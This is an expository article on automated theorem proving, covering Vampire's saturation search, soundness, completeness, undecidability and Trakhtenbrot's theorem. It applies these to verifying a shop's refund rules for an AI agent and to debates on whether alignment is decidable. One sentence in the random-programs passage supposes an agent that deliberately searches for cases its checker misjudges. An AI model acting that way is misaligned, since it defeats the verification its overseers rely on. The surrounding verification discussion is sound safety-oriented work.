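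The selection also has to be *fair*, meaning that every inference between clauses that stay in the search must happen eventually. Suppose a prover always picked the newest clause, and the shop's rules included A4. From Manager(f(k)) it could derive that the approver's supervisor is a manager, then the supervisor's supervisor, and so on forever, while the clause for A3 stayed among the passive ones. The prover would never find the contradiction, although one exists. Provers therefore alternate between light clauses and old ones in a fixed ratio, so that every passive clause eventually becomes the oldest and is selected.

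Even a prover that picks clauses well can be overwhelmed by their number. A thousand active clauses typically yield hundreds of thousands of inferences, according to *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008). Provers limit the number of clauses by deleting redundant ones. A clause is redundant if it follows from smaller clauses that the prover already has. For instance, once a prover has Manager(f(k)), it can delete the longer clause Manager(f(k)) ∨ AI(f(k)), because the shorter one implies it. It can also delete clauses that are true in every structure, like Refund(r) ∨ ¬Refund(r). An equation can also make a clause redundant. For example, given destination(k) = source(k), a prover can replace destination(k) with source(k) in another clause and delete the original.

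No algorithm can detect every redundant clause. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prover Vampire uses tests that take little computation and detect some of them. Better tests can help a prover solve new problems. Hajdu, Kovács and Voronkov (2025), in *Partial Redundancy in Saturation*, used a broader notion of redundancy to solve 24 problems that no prover had solved before.

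Provers differ in how much they process passive clauses. In the version of the loop named after the prover Otter, passive clauses are used to simplify others and can themselves be simplified. In the version named after Discount, which E uses, the prover leaves them untouched until it selects them, so each round is faster but some redundant clauses remain longer. Vampire offers both, as well as a third version that drops clauses it is unlikely to reach within the time limit. Kovács and Voronkov report cases where Vampire, given a time limit, found a proof in less than 5% of the time it needed without one. However, a dropped clause may have been essential to the proof.

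Recent versions of Vampire can use a neural network to select clauses. Suda trained one on successful proof attempts, rewarding it for choosing clauses that ended up in the proof. On problems outside the training set, with about ten seconds for each, Vampire solved 20% more with the network than with its default strategy. It also proved more than a hundred problems with the highest difficulty rating, about half of which had no recorded proof by any system. The network isn't given the names of symbols, because the same name can mean different things in different problems. It controls only the order of the inferences, not the rules, so a bad choice can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

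Even with good heuristics, a small change in settings can decide whether a prover finds a proof in a second or not at all. Vampire has more than 200 options, and Bártek and colleagues warn that even experts often misjudge which ones suit a problem. They advise users to run a *schedule*, a series of configurations tried until one succeeds. Developers build schedules by trying random configurations on training problems and keeping those that complement each other well. Schulz tested about 1,615 configurations for E and kept 420. E classifies each new problem by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether equality occurs, and then runs a schedule for that class.

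The proof a prover finds is often longer than it needs to be. For one problem about equations, Vampire produced a 62-step proof, and the mathematician Terence Tao challenged others to find a better one. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, cut it to 20 steps with a tool that breaks a proof into parts and uses Vampire and another prover, Twee, to prove each part again. In a larger test, the tool shortened a 151-step proof to 10 steps. Without such shortening, a manager who wants to understand why a policy guarantees something might give up on reading the proof.

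Vampire dates from 1993 and has been rewritten several times by its developers. It is currently the strongest theorem prover of its kind. At the 2025 world championship for automated provers, it won all eight divisions and solved more problems than all its competitors combined, according to TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025). FORSYTE, the Vienna group that co-develops Vampire, reported in *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) that the prover again won every theorem-proving category in July 2026. The organisers draw the problems from a general library and leave out those that most provers can solve, which would presumably exclude anything as easy as G1. Because the championship measures strength on hard logic problems, a shop with two hundred rules would still have to test Vampire on its own policy to learn how long the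 proofs take.

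## What a proof, a finished search and a timeout each tell you

A prover working on a constraint can stop because it has derived a contradiction, run out of clauses to process, or reached a limit on time or memory. A contradiction proves the constraint. Running out of clauses shows that the rules don't guarantee the constraint, as long as the prover discarded nothing it needed. Reaching a limit doesn't show whether the rules guarantee the constraint. In *Automatic Theorem Proving with Vampire*, Suda (2025) writes that a user may expect "yes" and a proof if the conjecture follows, and "ideally" a "no" otherwise.

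### Why a contradiction settles the matter

A calculus is *sound* if it derives a contradiction only from unsatisfiable clauses. To prove this for resolution, factoring and superposition, one checks for each rule that any structure that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. A structure that makes all the starting clauses true therefore makes every derived clause true. The empty clause is false in every structure, so if the prover derives it, no structure makes all the starting clauses true.

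Introducing Skolem functions doesn't fit this pattern, but it can't create a contradiction either, because it keeps a satisfiable set of formulas satisfiable.

The refutation in the previous section therefore proves that whenever A1, A2 and A3 are true, every refund has an approver who is not an AI. If the shop promotes a bot to manager, A3 becomes false and the proof no longer applies.

A program can have bugs even if the calculus it implements is sound. Kovács and Voronkov mention that Vampire came second to E-SETHEO at the 1999 championship. The organisers later disqualified E-SETHEO because one of its components, the prover E, turned out to be unsound.

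### Why a fair search finds every contradiction

A calculus is *refutationally complete* if, applied fairly, it eventually derives a contradiction from every unsatisfiable set of clauses. Completeness is harder to prove than soundness, and the usual proof starts with clauses that contain no variables. *The method "Model Elimination" of D.W.Loveland explained* (2016) uses the same approach for model elimination, another proof method.

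The argument starts from a theorem that Jacques Herbrand published in 1930. Take all the terms that the constants and functions in the clauses can form, such as k, f(k) and f(f(k)), and substitute them for the variables in every possible way. The resulting clauses are called *ground instances*. Herbrand's theorem implies that if a set of clauses is unsatisfiable, some finite set of its ground instances is unsatisfiable too. For G1, one instance of each clause is enough, with k for r and f(k) for p:

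- ¬Refund(k) ∨ Approved(f(k), k)
- ¬Approved(f(k), k) ∨ Manager(f(k))
- ¬Manager(f(k)) ∨ ¬AI(f(k))
- Refund(k)
- ¬Approved(f(k), k) ∨ AI(f(k))

Only four different atomic statements occur here, so a truth table with sixteen rows can confirm that these clauses are never all true together.

Resolution can refute any finite unsatisfiable set of this kind. We choose an atomic statement A, merge repeated literals and drop any clause that contains both A and ¬A, since it is always true. Then we resolve every clause A ∨ C with every clause ¬A ∨ D, keep the results C ∨ D, and throw away the clauses that mention A.

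The remaining clauses are still unsatisfiable. Suppose some assignment of truth values made them all true. If C is true in every discarded clause A ∨ C, making A false satisfies all the discarded clauses. If C is false in one of them, then D must be true in every discarded clause ¬A ∨ D, because each C ∨ D is true, and making A true satisfies all the discarded clauses. Either way, the original set would be satisfiable, but it is not. Each round eliminates one atomic statement. When none remain, the set is still unsatisfiable, so it must contain the empty clause.

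*Lifting* lets a prover work with variables, without identifying in advance which ground instances matter. Whenever two ground instances can be resolved, the clauses they came from can be resolved too, after factoring if necessary, and the ground result is an instance of the general one. For example, the first two clauses in the list give ¬Refund(k) ∨ Manager(f(k)), which is an instance of the prover's conclusion ¬Refund(r) ∨ Manager(f(r)). Every step of the ground refutation therefore has a counterpart among the clauses with variables. The counterpart of the last step is the empty clause, since no other clause has it as an instance.

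This shows that a refutation exists. To be certain of finding it, the search must also be fair, although it may skip inferences that have become redundant. Deleting clauses could destroy this guarantee if the refutation needs one of them. *A Comprehensive Framework for Saturation Theorem Proving* proves that an abstract version of the given-clause procedure is refutationally complete, even when the prover deletes clauses that a more general clause covers. The Otter and Discount loops are refinements of this version.

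None of this limits how long the search can take. Kovács and Voronkov say a prover will find a refutation "given enough time and space", but add that it is unreasonable to expect it to find one quickly, or at all.

### A search that finishes without a contradiction

Completeness also lets us interpret a search that runs out of clauses. A set of clauses is *saturated* when the prover can derive nothing from it that is new and non-redundant. Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026) explain in *Case Study* that if the procedure is complete and the saturated set contains no contradiction, the original clauses are satisfiable, because otherwise the procedure would have found a contradiction. The original clauses came from the rules and the negated constraint, so a structure that satisfies them is a countermodel.

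The shop's constraint G2, that nobody approves a refund they requested, is an example. Its negation is that somebody, m, requested and approved some refund, k. Together with the rules this gives six clauses:

1. ¬Refund(r) ∨ Approved(f(r), r), from A1
2. ¬Approved(p, r) ∨ Manager(p), from A2
3. ¬Manager(p) ∨ ¬AI(p), from A3
4. Refund(k), from the negation of G2
5. Requested(m, k), also from the negation of G2
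6. Approved(m, k), also from the negation of G2

Resolution derives exactly eight more clauses:

- ¬Refund(r) ∨ Manager(f(r))
- ¬Approved(p, r) ∨ ¬AI(p)
- ¬Refund(r) ∨ ¬AI(f(r))
- Approved(f(k), k)
- Manager(m)
- Manager(f(k))
- ¬AI(m)
- ¬AI(f(k))

Every further inference repeats one of these fourteen clauses, and none of them is empty. The rules therefore don't guarantee G2. The simplest realistic countermodel has one refund and one human manager, who both requested and approved it. The owner can now see what is missing from the policy and add G2 as a rule.

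A *finite model builder*, which looks for a countermodel with one object, then two, and so on, might return something odder. For G2, it finds a countermodel with a single object that is both a refund and a manager, and that requested and approved itself. This is legitimate because no rule excludes it. If the owner adds a rule that no refund is a manager, the builder needs two objects and finds the realistic case.

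When Vampire reports "Satisfiable", the rules and the *negated* constraint are true together in some structure. It is a mistake to read the message as approval of the constraint, because it means that the constraint does not follow from the rules.

The message is justified only if the search was complete. Suppose that, to save memory, a prover working on G1 discards clause 5, the assumption that only AIs approved k. The other four clauses soon saturate without a contradiction, although the rules do entail G1. According to Šinkarovs and Rawson, Vampire may give up in some incomplete configurations. It then does not report a countermodel, and the owner learns nothing about the constraint.

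### A search that never finishes

Now suppose the shop adds A4, that every manager has a supervisor who is also a manager, and the owner tests G2 again. A4 contributes the clause ¬Manager(p) ∨ Manager(g(p)), where g(p) is the supervisor of p. The search has already produced Manager(m), so unrestricted resolution continues as follows:

- Manager(g(m))
- Manager(g(g(m)))
- Manager(g(g(g(m))))

and so on without end. Each clause concerns a new term, so none makes another redundant, and no contradiction ever appears. Restrictions on which literals the prover may resolve can make this particular search stop.

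A finite model builder can easily find a countermodel here, because A4 lets a manager be their own supervisor. The earlier countermodel still works if m supervises m. Running a prover and a model builder side by side is therefore sensible.

The model builder also fails if the shop adds two more plausible rules: nobody supervises themselves, and a supervisor's supervisor also counts as one's supervisor. Any structure with a manager must then contain an endless chain of managers. A finite structure can satisfy the rules only if it has no managers, and hence no approvals or refunds, which makes G2 trivially true. G2 is false in some infinite structures, which entailment also covers, so the prover can't prove it. The model builder can't find a countermodel because none is finite.

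While a search is running, you can't tell whether a constraint has no proof or has one that would take another hour to find. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report a proof in algebra that Prover9 first took several hours to find, but found in 0.2 seconds with better settings. They also note that a prover may find a proof when the premises are listed in one order and miss it in another. The order of the premises doesn't affect what they entail, so a timeout can depend on something irrelevant to whether a proof exists.

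A failed proof search can still be a useful hint. To test whether a countermodel could have some convenient extra property, Bolan and colleagues ran two provers for about twenty minutes each, looking for a proof that it could not. If neither prover found one, they took this as heuristic evidence that such a countermodel might exist and looked for it, and in several cases they found it. They could then check the countermodel, whereas someone who concludes from a timeout that a policy lacks a guarantee has nothing comparable to check.

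### Which answers a search always reaches

For every question that reduces to entailment or satisfiability, deriving a contradiction establishes one of the two possible answers. A fair search always finds a contradiction if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever without establishing the other answer.

| Question | Always reached in principle, if correct | May never be reached |
|---|---|---|
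| May s do a? | Yes | No |
| Do the rules forbid s to do a? | Yes | No |
| Do the rules leave the action unregulated? | No | Yes |
| Do the rules guarantee constraint G? | Yes | No |
| Are the rules consistent? | No | Yes |
| Is rule A redundant? | Yes | No |
| Does the new policy allow anything the old one forbade? | No | Yes |

Checking whether an action is unregulated takes two searches, one for a proof that the action is permitted and one for a proof that it is forbidden. If either search succeeds, the action is regulated.

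The guaranteed answer is the one people want for some questions but not for others. Someone reviewing a policy change hopes that it allows nothing new, and a prover eventually confirms this whenever it is true. Someone checking the rules for consistency hopes that they contain no contradiction. A prover eventually finds any contradiction that exists, but it can't always confirm that there is none.

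Saturation and finite model builders supply many of the answers in the last column, but no program can supply all of them, because first-order validity is undecidable.

### Deny unless proved

Suppose a gateway lets the agent issue a refund only if a prover derives within two seconds that the rules permit it. If the rules permit the refund but the proof takes three seconds, the gateway blocks it and the customer has to wait for a human. If the rules don't permit the refund, a sound prover won't find a proof, so the gateway blocks it whether the search saturates or times out. A slow prover therefore makes the agent less useful, but it doesn't let through refunds that the rules don't permit.

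The opposite design, which allows every action the prover has not shown to be forbidden, is much riskier because every timeout lets an action through, including any forbidden action whose proof was too long to find in time.

"Deny unless proved" has two weaknesses. First, denying an action is unsafe when the rules require that action. If the agent has to read a file back after writing it, a gateway that blocks the read causes a violation. Second, contradictory rules entail every formula, including Permitted(s, a) for every s and a, so the gateway could let everything through.

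### Proofs from contradictory rules

Contradictions can be hard to spot even in a short text that many people have read. In 1982, the logician Raymond Smullyan published a puzzle about an asylum where every inhabitant is either a doctor or a patient, and either sane or insane. Sane inhabitants believe exactly the true statements, and insane ones believe exactly the false statements. The reader is given a few facts about who believes what and is supposed to deduce that all the doctors are insane and all the patients are sane.

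In 2021, the teachers of a logic course at Carnegie Mellon University set this puzzle as homework, to be solved with Vampire. *An Impossible Asylum* (Avigad, Baek and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the teachers tried it themselves, they asked Vampire, as a routine check, to derive a contradiction from the premises alone, and it found one within a few dozen milliseconds. Six of the twelve premises were enough. Smullyan's reasoning was correct, since the premises do entail his solution, but they also entail that all the doctors are sane. Vampire's proof ran to about two hundred lines, and Avigad and colleagues wrote two shorter ones that a person can follow.

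If the students had asked only for the expected solution, Vampire could have produced a valid proof of it. The same can happen to a shop whose two hundred rules contradict each other, because the prover may find a contradiction unrelated to the constraint.

The owner can check which premises the proof uses. If the negated constraint is not among them, the rules are contradictory and the proof is worthless as a guarantee. This check can miss a contradiction, because a proof may use the negated constraint even when the rules are contradictory, so the owner should also run the prover on the rules alone, as the teachers did, with a generous time limit.

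If that search finds nothing, the rules may still be contradictory. The best evidence of consistency is a structure in which all the rules are true and at least one refund occurs. For A1 to A4, this structure can consist of one refund and one human manager, Alice, who approves the refund and supervises herself.

The owner has to repeat these checks when the facts change, because a record of a bot approving a refund would contradict A2 and A3.

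### Twenty-two million questions about entailment

The Equational Theories Project is a large test of how often these outcomes occur. Terence Tao launched it in September 2024 to study *magmas*, which are sets with a single operation ◇ that combines two elements into one. The operation need not obey any other rule, so x ◇ y can differ from y ◇ x. The participants listed the 4,694 simplest equations, those that use ◇ at most four times, and asked whether each one entails each of the others. By April 2025 they had answered all 22,028,942 questions and checked every answer in the proof assistant Lean. The entailment holds in 8,173,585 cases and fails in 13,855,357.

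Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, later gave Vampire every question separately, without letting it infer one answer from others. Vampire alternated between searching for proofs and building finite models, with time limits of up to ten minutes. It proved every entailment that holds, all but 2,390 of them within the shortest limit. It also refuted 13,854,295 of the entailments that fail, nearly all with a finite countermodel. It left 1,062 questions unanswered, about one in twenty thousand, all of them about entailments that fail.

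In this experiment, a reader who took every final timeout as a "no" would have been right each time, but we know this only because people settled those cases by other means. Each question involves just two equations and one operation, whereas a company's policy may have dozens of predicates and hundreds of rules, so the success rate may not hold for such policies.

Only 310 of the 1,062 open questions require an infinite countermodel. The others have finite ones that Vampire's model builder failed to find. According to Janota and colleagues, such builders usually become impractical for models with more than about twenty elements, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. This matters less in some subjects. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) studies a more restricted kind of magma, in which every entailment that fails has a finite countermodel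 that a program could find automatically.

Saturation can detect a failed entailment even when no finite countermodel exists. Janota and colleagues examined 817 failed entailments that Vampire had detected by saturation. Longer runs of the model builder produced finite countermodels for 513 of them. Another program showed that at least 196 of the remaining 304 have no finite countermodel.

A saturated set is hard to interpret, but for problems that consist only of equations, Janota and colleagues show how to turn it into an explicit structure. The elements are the terms themselves. Each equation is a rule for replacing a larger term with a smaller one, and two terms count as equal if repeated replacement leads to the same result. One problem was whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ (y ◇ y))) entails x = (x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ x)). The first equation and the negation of the second yield no new clauses,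 so the set is saturated from the start, although every countermodel is infinite. Independent tools certified 261 of the 304 structures. The other 43 still lack an automatic check.

Automatic methods could not refute some of the false entailments, and about two dozen needed delicate constructions, each made for a single case. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof has more than 4,000 lines. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) continues this work for laws with five operations, using infinite structures described by a finite list of rules. It deals with laws whose only finite models have a single element, so no finite multiplication table can serve as a countermodel.

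The project also asked which entailments hold in all finite magmas. Restricting to finite magmas adds 820 entailments, much as G2 holds in every finite shop with an endless chain of supervisors. One finite case stayed open long after the rest: whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) entails x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. Participants several times obtained "proofs" that it does, but they had misplaced quantifiers, so the prover had proved a different formula. In December 2026, the mathematics blog post *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (theHigherGeometer, 2026) reported that mathematicians working with AI had disproved the entailment by finding a countermodel with 377 elements, and within hours they had found one with 197.

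## Why no prover can settle every question about a set of rules

Vampire left 1,062 of the twenty-two million algebra questions open, and people had to settle them by other means. No prover, however good, can settle every question about whether a set of rules entails a constraint. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that determines whether any given first-order formula is valid. They called this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. A program that could answer every question about entailment would be such a procedure, because a valid formula is one that follows from an empty set of rules.

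### Describing a machine with axioms

The proof starts from the question of whether a given program ever stops. No program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. Then someone could write a program G that takes the text of any program as input and uses D to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. If D outputs "it stops", G runs forever, and if D outputs "it runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own text, D's output about G is wrong in both cases.

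The next step is to turn questions about programs into questions about entailment. A very simple computer is enough for this. It has two counters, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction either adds 1 to a counter, or checks whether a counter is at 0 and subtracts 1 if it is not. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that two counters are enough for any computation, provided the numbers in them can grow without limit. Here is a short program for such a machine, which starts with both counters at 0:

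1. Add 1 to the first counter and go to instruction 2.
2. If the first counter is 0, stop. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to instruction 2.

Let At₁(x, y) mean that at some point the machine is about to carry out instruction 1 with x in the first counter and y in the second, and let s(x) be the number after x. Four axioms describe the program:

- The start: At₁(0, 0)
- Instruction 1: ∀x ∀y (At₁(x, y) → At₂(s(x), y))
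- Instruction 2, if the first counter is above 0: ∀x ∀y (At₂(s(x), y) → At₂(x, y))
- Instruction 2, if the first counter is 0: ∀y (At₂(0, y) → Stopped(0, y))

The statement "the machine stops" is ∃x ∃y Stopped(x, y). A prover can derive it by following the machine's steps, proving first At₂(s(0), 0), then At₂(0, 0), then Stopped(0, 0). Any other program for this machine translates into axioms in the same way. If a program stops after a million steps, there is a proof of this with about a million steps.

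If a machine never stops, its axioms don't entail that it does. The countermodel is a structure whose objects are the whole numbers, where s adds 1 and each At predicate is true of exactly those numbers that the machine has in its counters when it reaches that predicate's instruction. Stopped is true of nothing. All the axioms are true in this structure, because each one describes a step that the machine takes, but "the machine stops" is false.

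The axioms therefore entail "the machine stops" if and only if the machine stops. A prover that always answered correctly could determine, for every machine of this kind, whether it stops, and no program can do that.

Turing (1936) asked whether a machine that moves along a paper tape ever prints a 0. His axioms in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* describe the symbol on each square of the tape, the machine's position and its internal state. The first version contained a mistake that someone modelling an AI agent could easily make too. One axiom was supposed to ensure that squares away from the machine keep their symbols. Applying it requires a proof that a particular square is not the one the machine is working on, and Turing's axioms were too weak to prove this. Paul Bernays pointed out the errors, and Turing published a correction with an extra predicate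 for "x precedes y".

### From machines to permissions

Agent policies don't look much like axioms about counters. But Halpern and Weissman show that their policy format, in which a condition implies Permitted or ¬Permitted, has the same difficulty. Take any formula f that does not contain Permitted, and suppose the only policy is f → Permitted(t, t′), where t is a person or agent and t′ is an action. With no further facts, t may do t′ exactly when this formula is valid:

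(f → Permitted(t, t′)) → Permitted(t, t′)

The formula is equivalent to f ∨ Permitted(t, t′). If Permitted(t, t′) is true, both formulas are true. If it is false, then f → Permitted(t, t′) is true exactly when f is false, so the whole formula is true exactly when f is true.

If f does not contain Permitted, then f ∨ Permitted(t, t′) is valid exactly when f is valid. If f is false in some structure, we can change that structure so that nothing is permitted. The change doesn't affect f, so both halves of the disjunction are now false. Working out what a single policy permits can therefore be as hard as working out whether an arbitrary formula is valid.

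For example, f could be the formula "if the machine's axioms are true, the machine stops". The policy would then permit a refund exactly when the machine stops. No shop would write such a policy, so it matters how simple the condition can be before the problem becomes decidable. Turing noticed that all his formulas fit one short pattern of quantifiers, ∀∃∀ followed by a few more ∃. Halpern and Weissman use later results to show that the problem remains undecidable for much simpler conditions.

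In their first result, the condition's only predicate is Permitted, and its quantifiers switch between ∃ and ∀ only once. "If some member of staff may do everything, the agent may issue refunds" is a policy of this kind, with the condition ∃x ∀y Permitted(x, y). That policy is easy to analyse, but no procedure can analyse every policy of the same form. If every ∀ instead comes before every ∃ and there are no functions, the question is decidable, as Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel showed in 1928.

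The proof needs an extra step because the condition f now contains Permitted itself. Since f mentions no particular person or action, if f ∨ Permitted(t, t′) is valid, then in every structure either f is true or everyone may do everything. To find out whether f is valid, one then only has to check the structures where everyone may do everything, which is easy because Permitted can be replaced by "true". A procedure for analysing these policies would therefore also decide whether f is valid, which is impossible in general.

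A policy with the condition "there is an x such that for all y" is equivalent to a rule of the form "for all x there is a y". The shop's rules A1 (every refund has an approver) and A4 (every manager has a supervisor) have this second form. A4's Skolem function led to an endless search.

Halpern and Weissman's second result is that the problem is still undecidable without existential quantifiers. The policy has two variables, both under ∀, and its condition contains only Permitted and one function of a single argument, such as "the supervisor of x". The machine axioms make this plausible because they also need only two variables and one function, s, although they use several predicates and a constant. Avoiding functions is awkward in practice because policies often use them to name actions, such as enter(stacks) for entering the stacks of a library.

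The consistency of a set of rules is also undecidable. If we add to a machine's axioms the rule that it never stops, ∀x ∀y ¬Stopped(x, y), the resulting rules are consistent exactly when the machine runs forever.

### Why some non-entailments escape every method

A fair search with a complete calculus eventually finds a proof of every constraint that the rules entail. If a second program could identify every constraint that the rules don't entail in finite time, running the two side by side would decide every question about entailment, because one of them would eventually give the answer. Church and Turing showed that this is impossible, so the second program can't exist.

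*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes the same argument about a gatekeeper that reviews programs before they run. It has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. If both rulebooks were complete, the gatekeeper could search for both kinds of evidence at once and would always reach a verdict.

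He also shows that patching cannot close the gap. To apply his argument to entailment, suppose a reliable method for confirming non-entailment missed only finitely many cases. Its developers could add those cases to the program, which would then be complete, and that is impossible. Every reliable method therefore misses infinitely many non-entailments. This applies to saturation, to finite model builders and to any combination of the two. It also applies to an AI system that searches for countermodels, however capable, because it is also a program.

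There is also no way to calculate how long to wait for a proof. Suppose a company could compute, from the text of its rules and a constraint, a time within which the prover would find any proof that exists. If that time passed without a proof, the company would know that the rules don't entail the constraint. The problem would then be decidable, which it isn't. So every method of calculating time limits gives too short a limit for some rules and constraints.

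### Why finite structures do not remove the problem

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that it is also undecidable whether the constraint is true in every finite structure where the rules are true. This version of the problem fits a real shop, which has finitely many refunds and employees. Unlike in the general version, a program can always confirm that the constraint fails when it does, because it can check finite structures one by one until it finds a counterexample.

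A finite model builder with unlimited time and memory finds every such failure, because for any given number of objects there are only finitely many ways to choose which objects each predicate holds of and what value each function takes.

No program can confirm every constraint that holds in all finite structures. The proof again describes a machine with axioms, this time covering a complete run, with a first moment, a last moment at which the machine has stopped, and the correct step from each moment to the next. If the machine stops, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the axioms are true, but if it never stops, no finite structure makes them true, because the run would need infinitely many moments. A program that could confirm every truth about finite structures could therefore confirm that a machine runs forever whenever it does. We can already confirm that a machine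 stops by running it until it does, so the two methods together would decide whether any given machine stops, which no program can do.

*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem. It starts from an undecidable puzzle about matching strings of symbols rather than from Turing machines. It also proves a sharper version that needs only a single relation between two objects, such as the shop's predicate Supervises. An earlier version, *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq, A Constructive Approach to Finite Model Theory* (2020), notes that, as a consequence, no system of finite proofs can be complete for truth in all finite structures.

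| Structures that count | What a program can always confirm | What it may never confirm |
|---|---|---|
| All structures | The rules guarantee the constraint | They do not guarantee it |
| Finite structures only | The rules do not guarantee the constraint | They guarantee it |

A refutation covers structures of every size, so it still holds when we consider only finite ones. The restriction only adds truths that the prover can't prove. In the shop with the endless chain of supervisors, one such truth is G2, that nobody approves a refund they requested. A person can easily see that G2 holds there if the shop is finite, but no fixed collection of proof methods covers every case of this kind.

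Trakhtenbrot's theorem also limits finite model builders. No general method can calculate how large the smallest finite countermodel might be, so even if a model builder tries every structure with up to twenty objects and finds no countermodel, a larger one may exist.

### Does a finite AI system avoid the problem?

Real computers have finite memory, and some researchers argue that this makes the limits from the 1930s irrelevant to AI, at least for suitably designed systems. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume that someone has written a "judge", a function that decides whether an AI's output is acceptable for a given input. No procedure can determine for every possible AI whether its outputs always satisfy the judge. Melo and colleagues propose building only AI systems that are certain to stop.

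Their main example is a neural network whose input always has L bits. It performs a fixed amount of computation, so one could run it on all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge. A language model agent runs in a loop and might never stop, but a counter can force it to stop after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, though not necessarily practical to check, and that it does not by itself make a system aligned.

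Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem. He accepts that an exhaustive search can check any one finite system. But an AI that modifies itself could turn into many different systems, so he argues that a safety guarantee must hold for all finite configurations. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for all of them.

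Melo and colleagues are right about a single system with inputs of fixed length, but knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its safety decidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run another machine for n steps, and issue an unapproved refund if that machine has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if the other machine never stops, and no general procedure can determine that. Their example is decidable because the size of the input is limited, a restriction that Pérez-Acle also notes. Developers can meet this condition by limiting both the number of steps an agent takes and the amount of text it reads.

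Gumbau Mezquita is right that no algorithm can determine, for every property, whether it holds in all finite structures, but this doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular property does. The proof by refutation of G1 (every refund has an approver who is not an AI) covers shops of every size. If an agent rewrites itself but every version operates under A1 to A3, and those rules remain true, G1 holds for every version. A memory limit also makes the number of possible configurations finite, so the agent can't become just any finite system. Trakhtenbrot's theorem would matter if a developer needed one procedure to decide every property for systems of any size, but Gumbau Mezquita doesn't show that self-modifying AI requires one.

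The more serious problem for Melo and colleagues' approach is the amount of computation. Suppose an agent makes at most 100 tool calls and reads 10,000 bytes after each. That is 8 million bits of input, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for something closer to 2^80. They also propose running the judge on each output and replacing any it rejects, which avoids checking every input in advance but still requires someone to write the judge.

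Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a checker has to determine whether a program does something forbidden within T steps. Running the program for T steps gives the answer. For any checker that is always much faster, he constructs a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about it. He tested eight checkers this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for all T steps was always right about the program written against it, and the other seven were always wrong. For a machine with m bits of memory, the full run can take as long as 2^m steps.

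Proofs are therefore useful even where exhaustive search would work in principle. A short refutation can cover more cases than any computer could check one by one, although no prover will find such a refutation for every system.

### What the theorem does not rule out

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites results like these, on the computational limits of verification, to support its claim that AI alignment is not solvable. It also calls them "general worst-case results" and accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Church and Turing's theorem supports only this more cautious position.

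The theorem implies that every program fails on some questions about entailment, but there is no question on which every program fails. One program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", so one of them is correct on any given question. The difficulty is knowing which, and a proof or a countermodel can settle that.

A single question can still be extremely hard. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a machine tests these even numbers in order and stops if it finds an exception. The axioms describing the machine entail "the machine stops" exactly when the conjecture is false. Pérez-Acle uses a program like this as an example of short, readable code whose safety is an open mathematical problem. There is no exception below 4 × 10^18, so a prover that only followed the machine's steps would have no answer for a very long time. But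 the theorem doesn't rule out a proof of the conjecture by other means, and such a proof would show that the machine never stops.

Hard cases may also be rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random short programs. About 1.6% did something forbidden, and a test run of 64 steps missed only two of these. This is weak evidence about the policies companies write, and no reassurance about an agent that deliberately looks for cases its checker gets wrong.

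Developers can also choose which rules to use, an advantage the theorem doesn't take into account. Linux takes this approach with small programs called eBPF extensions. It runs only those that its verifier can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Likewise, a shop that gets no answer about its two hundred rules can rewrite them until the prover finds a proof.

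## Restricted logics in which the prover always answers

A shop can try to rewrite its rules in a form for which every search ends. A *fragment* of first-order logic is a part defined by a restriction on how formulas may be written. Logicians have found several decidable fragments, and most of their restrictions limit how many new objects the rules can force a prover to consider.

### Functions that feed themselves

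A4 (every manager has a supervisor who is also a manager) caused the endless search for G2. Its Skolem function g takes a person and returns a person, so a prover can keep applying g to its own result. The prover can't do this with f, the function from A1 (every refund has an approver), because f takes a refund and returns a person.

Plain first-order logic has only one kind of object, so it allows the term f(f(k)), the approver of an approver. In many-sorted logic, which Halpern and Weissman use, whoever writes the rules divides the objects into sorts, such as refunds and people, and fixes which sorts each function takes and returns. This excludes f(f(k)). Without A4, the six clauses for G2 (nobody approves a refund they requested) can then name only one refund, k, and two people, m and f(k). Substituting these terms for the variables in every possible way gives eight clauses without variables.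 The original six contradict each other exactly when these eight do, which a truth table can check.

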